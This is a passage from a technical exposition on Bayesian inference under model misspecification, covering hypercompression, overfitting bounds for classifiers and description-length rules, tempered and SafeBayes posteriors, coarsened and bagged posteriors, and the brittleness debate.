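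Barron's example is a milder version of this one. The truth was one of its hypotheses, so the average of the step densities could do no better than match it. Grünwald and van Ommen call the milder case "spurious compression" in their supplementary material. They also say that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who only wants a low log loss. The harm is to other uses of the posterior, such as estimating the regression function, choosing a model or judging how large the errors will be.

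### How much depends on the details

Grünwald and van Ommen call their experiment "evilly chosen", and points that lie exactly on the true curve are rare in practice, so they tested many variations. Polynomials, trigonometric functions and independent random inputs all gave essentially the same result, as did a uniform prior on p. The failure also occurred in Bayesian ridge regression. That method always uses all 50 inputs and relies on the prior to keep the coefficients small, so the failure isn't caused by averaging over models of different sizes. The effect was weaker but still present when the easy points had a small variance of their own, or lay elsewhere on a regression function that was not zero everywhere.

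Fixing the noise variance well above its best value helped, because it stops the posterior from moving to tiny variances. A commonly recommended prior whose spread depends on the data also worked well when half of the points were perfect, but it failed dramatically when their share was a little higher. Several non-Bayesian methods for choosing p, including the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria and various forms of cross-validation, had severe problems as well.

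Grünwald and van Ommen cite some evidence from real data, a preliminary report by Rianne de Heide on daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and on air pollution in London. In both datasets the noise appears to vary, and standard Bayes overfitted and did substantially worse than SafeBayes. Two datasets are too few to establish how common the problem is, but noise often varies with the input, and models often assume that it is constant.

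### A proof for classification

For classification there is a proof. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behavior of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, extended work they had first presented in 2004. A classifier here is a rule that gives a yes or no for every input. To apply Bayes' theorem, the analyst has to turn it into a probability distribution, and the usual way is to assume that the label differs from the classifier's answer with some unknown probability θ, the same for every input. If a classifier is wrong on a share q of m examples, then at the best-fitting θ the labels cost $mH(q)$ bits, where

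$$H(q)=q\log_2\frac1q+(1-q)\log_2\frac1{1-q}$$

is the binary entropy. It is 0 for a classifier that makes no errors, 0.469 for an error rate of 10% and 1 for one of 50%. A cost in bits is minus the base-2 logarithm of a probability, so the posterior favours the classifier with the lowest total cost for its prior and its labels.

In their counterexample, each input is an infinite string of bits, and classifier k outputs bit k. Classifier 0 is the good one, with an error rate of 10%. Suppose 40% of the examples are hard for the other classifiers and 60% are easy. These classifiers are all correct on easy examples, and each has an independent 50% chance of being correct on a hard one, so each has an error rate of 20%.

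After m examples, about 0.4m were hard. Any given bad classifier labels all of them correctly with probability $2^{-0.4m}$, so one of the first $2^{0.4m}$ or so has probably made no errors. If the prior falls only a little faster than 1/k, that classifier's prior probability is about $2^{-0.4m}$, so encoding it takes about 0.4m bits, and encoding the labels takes no more. The good classifier has a high prior probability, but encoding its errors takes 0.469m bits. The bad classifier therefore needs almost 0.07 fewer bits per example, and its lead in posterior probability grows exponentially. It will make errors as more examples arrive, but by then another classifier further down the list will have made none.

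The argument works whenever twice the bad classifiers' error rate is less than $H(L)$, where $L$ is the good classifier's error rate. The single most probable classifier can therefore have an error rate of up to almost $H(L)/2$, which is 23% for $L = 10\%$. This holds even if the good classifier's prior probability is arbitrarily close to 1, because that probability changes the comparison by only a fixed amount, while the other terms grow with $m$. Steeper priors lower the error rate the argument can establish. If the prior falls like $1/k^2$, the limit is $H(L)/4$, or 12%.

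If the model were correct, Doob's theorem would rule this out for a countable class like this one. The model is wrong because it assumes the same chance of error for every input, whereas the other bits reveal whether an example is easy or hard. Grünwald and Langford show that the posterior can fail even when the KL divergence between the truth and the closest hypothesis is arbitrarily small.

A better prior over classifiers would not help either. Grünwald and Langford consider a version where the good classifier is drawn at random, with exactly the probabilities that the prior assigns. The prior is then objectively correct about which classifier is best, but the posterior still fails whichever one is drawn. The failure comes from how the classifiers are converted into probability distributions. Grünwald and Langford described the problem to three Bayesians, who all said they would do this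 conversion the same way.

### One hypothesis, a random draw or a vote

These results concern the single classifier with the highest posterior probability. Full Bayesian prediction uses a vote of all the classifiers, weighted by posterior probability, which can cancel out errors that they make independently. Grünwald and Langford therefore changed the example for their result about the vote. The good classifier now guesses on hard examples too, and all the bad classifiers make the same mistake on a small share of the easy ones. Voting can't correct a mistake that nearly all the classifiers make. If the best classifier is wrong 10% of the time, the vote can be wrong up to almost 14.6% of the time, however many training examples there are.

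They also prove that the vote's average error rate can't exceed $H(L)$ in the long run. Whenever the vote is wrong, the predictive distribution gave the true label a probability of at most one half, so its log loss was at least one bit. The predictive bound limits the total log loss to about $mH(L)$ bits, so the vote can be wrong at most about $mH(L)$ times. For L = 10% this allows an error rate of 47%, which is barely better than guessing. The vote's worst-case error rate lies between the two figures, and Grünwald and Langford suspect that it is at least $H(L)/2$.

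One obvious remedy, making the model convex by adding every average of its hypotheses, can make the classifications worse. Grünwald and Langford show this with three classifiers. On each example, one of them, picked at random, gives the right answer, and the other two both copy the result of a single coin flip. Each classifier has an error rate of one third. An equal mixture of the three has a lower log loss than any of them, 0.79 bits per example instead of 0.92, because it gives the right answer probability one whenever all three agree. But half of the time, the two that copy the coin flip are both wrong and outweigh the third, so the mixture has an error rate of one half. A convex model would lead the posterior to this mixture because of its low log loss, even though its classifications are no better than guessing.

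A second remedy is to let the noise rate depend on the input, as some decision tree methods do by estimating a separate rate in each leaf. With enough leaves, this removes the misspecification, but the model becomes much larger and may need far more data. Grünwald and Langford accept that their exact example is unlikely to occur in practice, and conclude only that more research is needed into which kinds of misspecification are harmful.

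### The exact worst case

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, settled how bad the single best-scoring classifier can be. They study the description-length rule, a version of the method in Zhang's example, which here picks the classifier with the smallest total cost in bits. In the worst case, its error rate on new examples tends to

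$$1-2^{-H(L)}.$$

For L = 10% the limit is 27.8%, compared with the earlier lower bound of 23%.

Their construction is simpler than the earlier one because it doesn't divide examples into hard and easy. Each bad classifier is wrong independently with some probability L′ on each example, so it makes no errors on m examples with probability $(1-L')^m$. The first bad classifier with no errors therefore takes about $m\log_2\frac{1}{1-L'}$ bits, and the rule selects it over the good classifier if this is less than $mH(L)$. Solving for L′ gives the formula above. With 1,000 examples, L = 10% and L′ = 25%, the good classifier takes about 468 bits, even with a prior probability of 0.1, while the first bad classifier with no errors typically takes about 432. The rule then selects the bad classifier, which has a 25% error rate on new examples.

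No prior or data source can produce a higher error rate than this in the limit. The good classifier always gives a description of about $mH(L)$ bits, so the rule never selects a classifier with a longer one. Few classifiers can have a high prior probability, and a classifier with a high error rate is very unlikely to fit the sample well unless there are a great many candidates. Together these facts imply the bound on the error rate.

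The next table compares this exact result with what Grünwald and Langford proved about the posterior vote. All figures are worst cases over the prior and the data source.

| Error rate of the best classifier | Description-length rule, exact limit | Posterior vote, can be nearly as high as | Posterior vote, long-run average at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 8.1% |
| 5% | 18.0% | 7.8% | 28.6% |
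| 10% | 27.8% | 14.6% | 46.9% |
| 20% | 39.4% | 25.9% | 72.2% |

The limit for the description-length rule is always below 50%, so the rule still does better than guessing. But the ratio of this limit to the best error rate can be arbitrarily large. It is about 3 when the best error rate is 10% and more than 5 when it is 1%.

Zhu and Srebro also multiply the prior's penalty by a factor λ, so that selecting a classifier with low prior probability requires stronger evidence. For L = 10%, the worst-case error falls to 17% with λ = 2 and 11% with λ = 10. No fixed λ eliminates the excess error, but a λ that grows like the square root of the number of examples does. If λ is well below 1, the selected classifier can be worse than guessing.

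When the labels are a classifier's answers with random noise added, the standard rule with λ = 1 converges to the best error rate, but the speed depends on the prior and the source. Zhu and Srebro report that for any sample size, there are priors and sources for which the error rate is still clearly above the best one.

Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026) extend the analysis to posteriors in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, considering the average error rate of a classifier drawn at random from the posterior. If the analyst first estimates the noise level θ from the data and then computes the posterior, the worst case is again exactly $1-2^{-H(L)}$. A full Bayesian posterior, which averages over θ, can do at least as badly, but nobody has proved a matching upper bound for it. Changing the prior on θ doesn't help, because every fixed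 prior gives the same behaviour in the limit. The rule that estimates θ can avoid the inconsistency only if the prior on θ changes with the sample size, and such a prior is hard to defend as a statement of belief.

A classifier drawn at random from the posterior and a majority vote over the posterior can perform very differently. The proof by Zhu and colleagues uses the same construction with independent errors. A majority vote of 101 classifiers that each err independently on 25% of examples is wrong on fewer than one in a million. If the posterior is spread over many such classifiers, its vote will be far more accurate than even the good classifier. This is hypercompression again, and whether it does harm depends on whether one predicts with the vote or with a classifier drawn from the posterior.

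### Priors that favour short programs

A particular prior might behave much better than the worst case over all priors. Manoj and Srebro (2023), in *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length*, studied the prior that theorists of universal prediction favour, which gives shorter computer programs higher probability. Their rule picks the shortest program that fits every label in the sample, including the noisy ones. This corresponds to λ = 0, where the worst prior can raise the error rate to nearly 100%.

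The shortest program does much better than that. If some program of finite length has an error rate L below 50%, and the inputs satisfy a mild condition that lets short programs tell them apart, the shortest program's error rate tends to at most $1-2^{-H(L)}$, the same formula as before. If the errors are random noise that doesn't depend on the input, the limit is exactly $2L(1-L)$, or 18% for L = 10%.

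Misspecified posteriors can overfit because a short program can memorise noise in a way that worsens its predictions on new inputs. Suppose a good program is wrong on 100 of 1,000 examples. Storing a list of the exceptions would hardly affect its answers on new inputs, but the list would take 2,000 bits even at 20 bits per exception. A shorter program flips 10% of all answers using a pseudo-random function whose seed, or starting number, happens to make it flip exactly the right 100 in the sample. Such a seed takes only about 469 bits. On new inputs, the function still flips 10% of the answers, but at random. The program is then wrong when it keeps a wrong answer (9% of inputs) or flips a right one (another 9%), so its total error rate is 18%.

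Manoj and Srebro leave open whether the shortest program's error can exceed $2L(1-L)$ for any source of data. Zhu and Srebro's upper bound also covers program-length priors with λ = 1, but their lower bound doesn't carry over directly, because their prior contains only classifiers that each output a single input bit. A prior over all programs also contains a short program that takes a majority vote of the first 101 bits, and in their example that program would be almost perfect. A rich enough class can thus contain the mixture that makes a smaller class fail. For any particular source of data, though, one would have to show that such a program exists and is short.

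The seed argument relies on programs that can take extremely long to run, so it does not cover hypotheses that are practical to compute. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves a similar result for neural networks with binary inputs. The result covers the smallest network that fits all the noisy labels and a network drawn at random from those that fit, which amounts to a draw from a posterior that allows no training errors. In both cases, the error rate on new examples is only moderately above the best possible rate, provided the sample is not too large relative to the number of distinct inputs.

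## Repairing misspecified inference by giving the data less weight

In the regression experiments with perfect data points, the posterior left the flat line for wiggly curves even though the prior favoured the line. One remedy is to give the data less weight, by raising the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

$$\text{posterior}_\eta\ \propto\ \text{prior}\times\text{likelihood}^{\,\eta}$$

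A generalised, tempered or power posterior raises the likelihood to a power η before combining it with the prior. Ordinary Bayes is the case η = 1, and with η = 0 the posterior equals the prior. For η between 0 and 1, n observations carry the weight of ηn observations.

Suppose a model assumes normal data with variance 1 and an unknown mean, which has a standard normal prior. The generalised posterior is then normal, with a mean of ηn/(ηn + 1) times the sample average and a variance of 1/(ηn + 1). The table is for 100 observations that average 0.5. Their true standard deviation is 2, so the standard error of the average is 0.20.

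| η | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.495 | 0.10 |
| 1/4 | 0.481 | 0.20 |
| 1/100 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ordinary posterior is half as wide as it should be, and η = 1/4 makes the width about right. But Jewson notes that a single learning rate can't in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter. If the model had a second mean, for data with a true standard deviation of 0.5, correcting the width of its posterior would require η = 4.

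In a small model with plenty of data, a fixed η mainly changes the width of the posterior. In a model with many parameters, it can also move the posterior's centre, because the prior then shrinks the coefficients more.

### Why a small enough η restores convergence

Kleijn and van der Vaart's convergence theorem requires some small power of the likelihood ratio between a hypothesis f and the KL-closest one, $f_{\mathrm{KL}}$, to have an expected value below 1. Tempering applies such a power, η, to the likelihood itself. In the normal example with true mean 0, the expected value for the hypothesis with mean θ is

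$$\exp\left(\tfrac12\,(4\eta^2-\eta)\,\theta^2\right),$$

which is at most 1 for every θ exactly when η ≤ 1/4. De Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, show that for normal data this critical value is always the assumed variance divided by the true one.

Grünwald and van Ommen explain why such an η works. They replace each hypothesis f with a reweighted version of the truth $f_\star$:

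$$f^{(\eta)}=f_\star\left(\frac{f}{f_{\mathrm{KL}}}\right)^{\eta}$$

If η is at or below the critical value, the total probability under $f^{(\eta)}$ is at most 1, and we can assign any shortfall to an extra outcome that never occurs. The reweighted model is well-specified because the reweighted version of $f_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is $f_\star$. In Bayes' theorem for this model, $f_\star$ and $f_{\mathrm{KL}}$ contribute the same factor to every hypothesis, so they cancel and leave the generalised posterior. We can therefore compute that posterior without knowing $f_\star$. In the normal example with η = 1/4, the reweighted hypotheses are the normal distributions with mean θ and the correct variance, 4.

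No average of hypotheses can be closer to the truth than the truth itself, so hypercompression cannot occur in the reweighted model. De Heide and colleagues restate a theorem of Grünwald and Mehta that, for every η below the critical value, bounds the expected distance between $f_{\mathrm{KL}}$ and a hypothesis drawn from the generalised posterior. The bound tends to zero if the prior puts enough mass near $f_{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the theorem needs no separate limit on the model's complexity. However, reaching a given accuracy takes roughly 1/η times as much data, or 2.5 times as much if η = 0.4.

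Some problems have no positive critical value. If the model is normal and the data have much heavier tails, the expected value can be infinite for every η above 0. De Heide and colleagues prove that generalised linear models, which include linear and logistic regression, have a positive critical value if large outputs are exponentially rare, the model contains the true regression function, and the inputs and parameters are bounded. The noise can otherwise be badly misspecified.

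Exact ties are another exception. With a fair coin and the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value is $\tfrac12(1.5^{\eta}+1.5^{-\eta})$, which exceeds 1 for every positive η. Even with η = 0.1, the posterior odds after a million tosses are typically about $4\times10^{17}$ to 1 in favour of one of the two hypotheses, though both are equally wrong.

### SafeBayes

The critical value depends on the unknown truth, so the analyst has to estimate a suitable η. SafeBayes does this as follows.

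1. List candidate values. Grünwald and van Ommen use 25, from 1 down to 1/256, each about 0.79 times the one before.
2. For each η, go through the observations in order, and before each one compute the generalised posterior from all the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the expected log loss on the next observation for a hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior, and add up these losses.
4. Choose the η with the smallest total.

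It may seem more natural to choose η by ordinary Bayesian means, either with a prior on η or by picking the value that makes the data most probable, a method known as empirical Bayes. Empirical Bayes minimises the total log loss of the averaged forecasts. For each observation, the two methods add up different quantities:

$$\underbrace{-\ln E_\theta\left[f(x_i\mid\theta)\right]}_{\text{empirical Bayes}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{E_\theta\left[-\ln f(x_i\mid\theta)\right]}_{\text{SafeBayes}}$$

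Under hypercompression, the averaged forecast has a far lower log loss than the single hypotheses. Empirical Bayes therefore tends to select the η at which hypercompression is worst, usually near 1, while SafeBayes avoids that value.

Grünwald and van Ommen tested this in ridge regression, where 1/η acts as the penalty on large coefficients. Analysts routinely estimate this penalty by empirical Bayes, which gave the best results of all the methods when the model was correct but failed badly when half of the observations were noise-free. Putting a prior on η did no better in that case.

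SafeBayes selected η ≈ 0.4 in the polynomial experiment with 100 observations, and its curve stayed close to the true flat line. In the main experiment it soon identified the right number of inputs, and it did only slightly worse than ordinary Bayes when the model was correct. In ridge regression it even beat ordinary Bayes under a correct model, because the true coefficients were much smaller than the prior implied. With coefficients drawn from the prior instead, ordinary Bayes did as well or slightly better.

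De Heide and colleagues found the same failure with two priors designed to keep most coefficients near zero, the Bayesian lasso and the horseshoe. The curves were sums of sine and cosine waves, and half of the points were again perfect. Prediction error at first rose with more data for both standard methods, while the lasso with η = 0.25 gave excellent results. In a similar logistic regression, η = 0.125 predicted substantially better than η = 1.

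The gains on the Seattle temperature and London air-pollution data were much smaller. SafeBayes reduced the lasso's mean squared error on test data by 2% for temperature (from 6.16 to 6.04) and by 5% for pollution (from 1,201 to 1,142). These examples show that tempering can help on real data, but they don't show that ordinary Bayes fails badly there.

The theory behind SafeBayes is also incomplete. In their supplement, Grünwald and van Ommen describe a proof of convergence that requires bounded likelihood ratios, which rules out ordinary normal regression. The proof also applies to an average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far, not to the final posterior. The chosen η depends on the order of the data, even when the order carries no information. The method is slow, since 25 candidate values and 1,000 observations require 25,000 posteriors. Its candidate values stop at 1, although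 de Heide and colleagues found that a larger η works best in logistic regression when the prior is centred at zero and the best coefficients are far from it.

Since η comes from outside Bayes' rule, the resulting distribution no longer gives the probability of each hypothesis given the data under the analyst's model. Grünwald and van Ommen suggest that someone who mainly wants to understand the data should treat an η far below 1 as a warning that the model needs revision.

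### When the data choose the learning rate

Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, study smooth models with finitely many parameters, where η shrinks as the sample grows and may depend on the data in any way. They prove that if η shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the posterior still approaches a normal distribution around the maximum likelihood estimate and narrows to a point. Otherwise the result fails, because the effective sample size ηn no longer grows without limit.

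A stricter condition applies to the posterior mean, which has the same large-sample distribution as the maximum likelihood estimate only if η shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. In the normal example, the prior pulls the posterior mean towards zero by a fraction of about 1/(ηn), which is small compared with the sampling error, of order $1/\sqrt n$, only if $\eta\sqrt n$ is large.

Ray and colleagues also simulated five ways of choosing η in a linear regression that omits a relevant input. As the sample grew from 100 to 5,000, the η from SafeBayes and from cross-validation with squared error approached a constant. Cross-validation with the log loss of the averaged forecast gave an η that fell roughly like 1/n, too fast for the theorem to apply. This is probably because the model fixes the noise variance at 1, while the omitted input raises the actual variance to 2, and a posterior that stays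 wide makes the averaged forecast wide enough to match the actual variance. Scoring the averaged forecast can therefore make η too small as well as too large.

### Conditioning on nearby data

An η of order 1/n can also be a deliberate choice. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of data that do follow the model. Instead of conditioning on the observed data exactly, they condition on the uncorrupted data lying within some distance of them. If the distance is measured by KL divergence and has an exponential prior with mean 1/α, the resulting *coarsened posterior* is approximately a generalised posterior with

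$$\eta=\frac{1}{1+n/\alpha}.$$

The effective sample size ηn can never exceed α, however much data there is.

Their example gives prior probability one half to the hypothesis that a coin is fair and one half to the alternative that its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. To tolerate corruption that shifts the share of heads by about ε = 0.02, they use α = 1/(2ε²) = 1,250. The table gives the probability that the coin is fair.

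| Tosses | Ordinary posterior, 51% heads | Coarsened posterior, 51% heads | Coarsened posterior, 56% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 96% | 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.00005% | 96% | 0.4% |

The ordinary posterior eventually rejects fairness when the deviation is one percentage point. The coarsened posterior does not, but it still rejects fairness when the deviation is six points.

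Coarsening also handles the tie between 0.4 and 0.6, which no fixed η can do. With α = 1,250, the typical odds fall from about 90 to 1 after 10,000 tosses to less than 2 to 1 after a million.

Miller and Dunson also apply the method to counting groups. Their data come from two groups with slightly skewed distributions, and the model describes each group with a normal curve. As the sample grows, the ordinary posterior puts its weight on more and more curves, which fit the skew more exactly, while the coarsened posterior concentrates on two. The extra curves are harmless when estimating the overall density but misleading about the number of groups.

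However, the coarsened posterior never concentrates, even if the data are uncorrupted. With α = 1,250, a 95% interval for a nearly fair coin's chance of heads never gets narrower than about ±2.8 percentage points. The analyst also has to decide how much corruption to allow for, and can't determine this from the data alone.

### Averaging over resampled datasets

Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, leave the likelihood alone and perturb the data. They draw M observations with replacement from the original n, compute an ordinary posterior, repeat this 50 to 100 times and average the posteriors. The variance of this *bagged posterior* has two parts, the average width of the separate posteriors and the spread of their centres. In the normal example it is about

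$$\frac{\text{assumed variance}+\text{actual variance}}{M}.$$

If M = n, with an actual variance of 4 and an assumed variance of 1, the bagged posterior's variance is 5/n. The correct variance is 4/n, and the ordinary posterior gives 1/n. In large samples from smooth models, the bagged posterior with M = n is wide enough for every parameter at once, which a single η can't guarantee. If the model is correct, M = n makes the variance twice what it should be, and M = 2n would be right. Huggins and Miller estimate the best M by comparing the ordinary and bagged variances, and they treat a value well below 2n as a sign that the ordinary posterior is overconfident. But *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) points out that the bagged posterior is still not efficient.

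Choosing between models requires much smaller resamples, according to their companion paper, *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020). In the two-coin example, suppose 5,050 of 10,000 tosses come up heads, so that the ordinary odds for 0.6 are $4\times10^{17}$ to 1. With resamples of 10,000 tosses, about 84% favour 0.6, and the bagged probability of 0.6 is also about 84%. With resamples of 100 tosses, the bagged probability is about 54%, which better reflects how little the data distinguish two equally wrong hypotheses.

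### Failures that no learning rate repairs

Tempering can't make up for a prior with too little mass near the truth. In the simplified version of Freedman's die, it makes the problem worse, because it weakens the evidence against the wrong distribution Q while the good approximations keep their tiny prior weights.

Nor does tempering change which hypothesis is KL-closest, so it doesn't help when that hypothesis is the wrong target. In the earlier example with 1% recording errors, the normal model still leads to a mean near 10, far from nearly all the data. The remedy that Jewson reviews is to replace the log loss with another loss:

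$$\text{posterior}\ \propto\ \text{prior}\times\exp\left(-\eta\sum_{i=1}^n \text{loss}(x_i,\theta)\right)$$

With absolute error as the loss, the posterior concentrates near the median, which is close to 0. In classification, the loss can count mistakes, so the analyst doesn't have to turn each classifier into a probability distribution. But a loss has no natural scale. Multiplying it by ten makes the posterior much narrower without changing the target, so the analyst still has to calibrate η.

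The choice of loss also limits what the posterior can be used for. The parameter value that predicts best under squared error may differ from the one that predicts best under absolute error, and Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how a single posterior could provide both.

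## Opposite conclusions from nearly identical models

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) proved in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that two models can be arbitrarily close by a standard measure and still lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. They call this extreme sensitivity *brittleness*. Analysts who know that their model is false usually hope that it is close enough to the truth for the error not to matter, but closeness by such a measure does not guarantee this.

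Their measure of closeness is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance is one millionth, the two probabilities of any event differ by at most one millionth.

### A small gap in a density

Suppose a measurement lies between 0 and 1. The "low" hypothesis gives it the density 2(1 − x), the "high" hypothesis gives it the density 2x, and each hypothesis has prior probability one half. Ten independent measurements are all close to 0.2. Each is about four times as probable under the low hypothesis as under the high one, so the posterior odds in favour of the low hypothesis are about $4^{10}$, or roughly a million to one.

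Now we alter the low hypothesis near just one of the ten observations, multiplying its density by $10^{-12}$ in an interval one millionth wide around that observation and rescaling it so that it still integrates to 1. The likelihood is a product of ten densities, one of which is now $10^{-12}$ times as large, so the odds reverse.

| | Original low hypothesis | Altered low hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
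| Probability of a value below 0.5 | 75% | 74.99996% |
| Density at the chosen observation | 1.6 | $1.6\times10^{-12}$ |
| Posterior odds, low against high | 1,000,000 to 1 | 1 to 1,000,000 |

The total variation distance between the two versions is about 1.6 millionths. More data would not prevent the reversal. After a million measurements near 0.2, the original model would give extremely high odds in favor of the low hypothesis, but setting that hypothesis's density to zero in the same gap would still rule it out.

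Measurement precision matters because the gap must cover every value the instrument would have recorded in the same way. If the instrument rounds to two decimal places, the gap must be 0.01 wide, and it removes 1.6% of the probability. For a coin toss, no small gap is possible. Owhadi and colleagues illustrate this with a bag that holds one two-headed coin and 101 others. Someone draws a coin and gets heads on all ten tosses. If the other coins land heads 49% of the time, the probability of having drawn the two-headed coin is 92.5%. An analyst who thinks there are only 99 others, all exactly fair, gets 91.2%.

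### What the theorems assume

The first brittleness theorem starts from a model with hypotheses $\mu_\theta$ and a prior over them. It assumes that no hypothesis concentrates its probability on single values:

$$\lim_{\delta\to0}\ \sup_{x,\,\theta}\ \mu_\theta\big(\text{values within }\delta\text{ of }x\big)=0$$

The theorem applies to any tolerance α > 0 and any quantity of interest, such as the mean or the chance of exceeding a threshold. It concerns all the priors that result from moving each hypothesis by less than α in total variation. If the measurements are precise enough, the posterior expectations under these priors range at least from the lowest to the highest value of the quantity that the original prior allows. The required precision depends on α but not on the number of observations or their values. The theorem also holds for a distance based on weak closeness.

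Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, illustrate the mechanism with a family of densities on the interval from 0 to 1. The parameter θ has a uniform prior, and a density with θ near 1 puts most of its probability near 1. The single observation is 0.5, and the quantity of interest is the mean, whose posterior expectation is 0.5 by symmetry. The altered model reduces every density with θ below 0.999 to a billionth of its former height in a narrow gap around 0.5. The densities with θ above 0.999 have only 0.1% of the prior probability and also make 0.5 improbable, but they now receive about 99.9% of the posterior probability. This raises the posterior expectation of the mean to more than 0.99. A mirror-image alteration would bring it close to 0.

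In a second theorem, the analyst specifies the joint prior distribution of the first k moments of the unknown distribution (the averages of $X$, $X^2$ and so on up to $X^k$) and leaves everything else open. For distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, the posterior expectation of the mean can come arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 as the precision improves, no matter how large k is or how many observations there are. The only condition is that the specified moments have a joint probability density.

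Wallstrom and Higdon (2013), in *Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, give a simple construction for k = 1. The mean θ has a uniform prior. For each θ up to 0.99, the hypothesis puts all its probability on θ itself, so it can't produce two different observations. For each θ above 0.99, the hypothesis puts nearly all its probability close to θ and spreads the tiny remainder over the observed values. Even if a million different observations all lie below 0.1, only the hypotheses with a mean above 0.99 can have produced them.

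The precision this requires can be extreme. For a single observation and a uniform prior on the moments, the highest possible posterior expectation of the mean is at least

$$1-4e\left(\frac{2k\delta}{e}\right)^{1/(2k+1)},$$

where δ is the precision. This bound, from *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013), reaches 0.9 at a precision of one millionth if the analyst specifies one moment, but only at about $2\times10^{-44}$ if the analyst specifies ten. No instrument comes close to that. The bound doesn't rule out brittleness at coarser precision, but Owhadi and colleagues accept that, for a fixed precision, the effect may disappear once the analyst specifies enough moments.

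### Learning against robustness

An obvious remedy is to forbid hypotheses that make the observed data extremely improbable. Owhadi and colleagues examine this remedy in a problem where the unknown is the share of a distribution at or above 3/4. They assume only that the distribution's mean, averaged over the prior, is 3/8, so the prior expectation of the share is at most one half. One prior that reaches this limit gives probability one half to a distribution concentrated entirely at 3/4 and one half to a distribution concentrated entirely at 0.

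They then require every hypothesis to give the data a probability within a factor α of some reference value. The likelihoods of two hypotheses can now differ by at most a factor of α². With minute changes that let both distributions produce the data, the posterior expectation of the share can rise to

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}.$$

The limit is 0.5 for α = 1, 0.8 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. If the tolerance instead applies to each observation separately, its effect compounds. With a tolerance of 1% per observation, the limit is 0.55 after 10 observations, 0.88 after 100 and 0.999999998 after 1,000.

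Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning and robustness conflict. With α = 1, the data are equally probable under all hypotheses, so the posterior is perfectly robust but equals the prior. Any increase in α allows the data to shift the posterior away from the prior, but also allows changes to the model to shift it.

This follows from Bayes' theorem, since data can change the odds between hypotheses only to the extent that their likelihoods differ. But the two kinds of change are not equally worrying, because in ordinary learning the analyst chooses the likelihoods before seeing the data, while in the worst case of these theorems someone can choose them afterwards.

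### Alterations fitted to the data

Wallstrom and Higdon make this their main objection. In their example, each hypothesis is a beta density with mean θ, and θ has a uniform prior. They generated four observations with θ = 0.30, getting 0.15, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.40, which give a posterior mean of 0.26. If every density with θ below 0.99 had narrow gaps at those four observations, the posterior mean would rise above 0.99, even though the chance of four values of 0.40 or less is about $10^{-38}$ when θ = 0.99. Wallstrom and Higdon point out that nobody would know where to put the gaps before seeing the data, and that nobody would believe in them afterwards.

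A short calculation supports them. Suppose someone alters each hypothesis by at most α in total variation before seeing the data, and the data then come from a hypothesis drawn from the original prior. The probabilities of samples of size n change by at most nα, so the average total variation distance between the original and altered posteriors is at most 2nα. For ten measurements and an alteration of 1.6 millionths, this bound is about 0.00003. A gap placed in advance would therefore almost never matter. The bound becomes uninformative as n approaches 1/α, and it doesn't cover data that are very improbable under the original model.

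In reply, Owhadi and colleagues say that Bayesian sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst prior given the data, so the objection would dismiss the whole method. Owhadi and Scovel, in an update also titled *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, add that the worst priors are directions of instability rather than isolated oddities, and that these directions become more numerous as data accumulate. The first point is fair to anyone who reports worst-case ranges over such broad classes of priors, but it can equally be taken as a reason to use narrower classes.

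Evans takes the second view in *Review (MR3407720) for Mathematical Reviews*. If a class includes priors concentrated on the extreme values of the quantity of interest, brittleness is automatic and uninformative, and Evans sees no clear reason to judge robustness by the class that fixes only the moments. He also argues that every real measurement has finite precision, so continuous distributions only approximate a finite problem. A paradox that vanishes when everything is finite would then show that the mathematics lacks some regularity condition. Owhadi and Scovel answer that brittleness persists in any sufficiently fine discretisation.

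Evans recommends first checking whether the data are surprising under every hypothesis, and then whether they conflict with the prior. He expects inferences to be highly sensitive to the prior exactly when the data conflict with it. The altered beta model would fail the first check, since none of its hypotheses gives the four observations a reasonable probability.

The two sides are closer here than their papers' titles suggest. In *When Bayesian Inference Shatters*, Owhadi and Scovel observe that Bayesian inference has succeeded where people could check its accuracy by other means, such as repeated experiments. They worry most about climate models and assessments of catastrophic risk, where such checks are often impossible. They also don't regard the problem as unique to Bayesian methods, and they acknowledge that the core mechanism resembles one that Raghu Bahadur and Leonard Savage used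 in 1956 to prove that certain nonparametric procedures cannot exist.

### When a small change has a small effect

Wallstrom and Higdon also object to total variation itself. Bayes' theorem uses only the densities at the observed values, and closeness in total variation puts no limit on those densities, because a finite set of points usually has probability zero under a continuous distribution.

Owhadi and Scovel doubt that KL divergence, the natural alternative, helps. Discrete data can't establish that two distributions are close in KL divergence, and in infinite-dimensional problems the divergence is often infinite. By contrast, it would take an enormous amount of data to tell apart two models within a billionth of each other in total variation.

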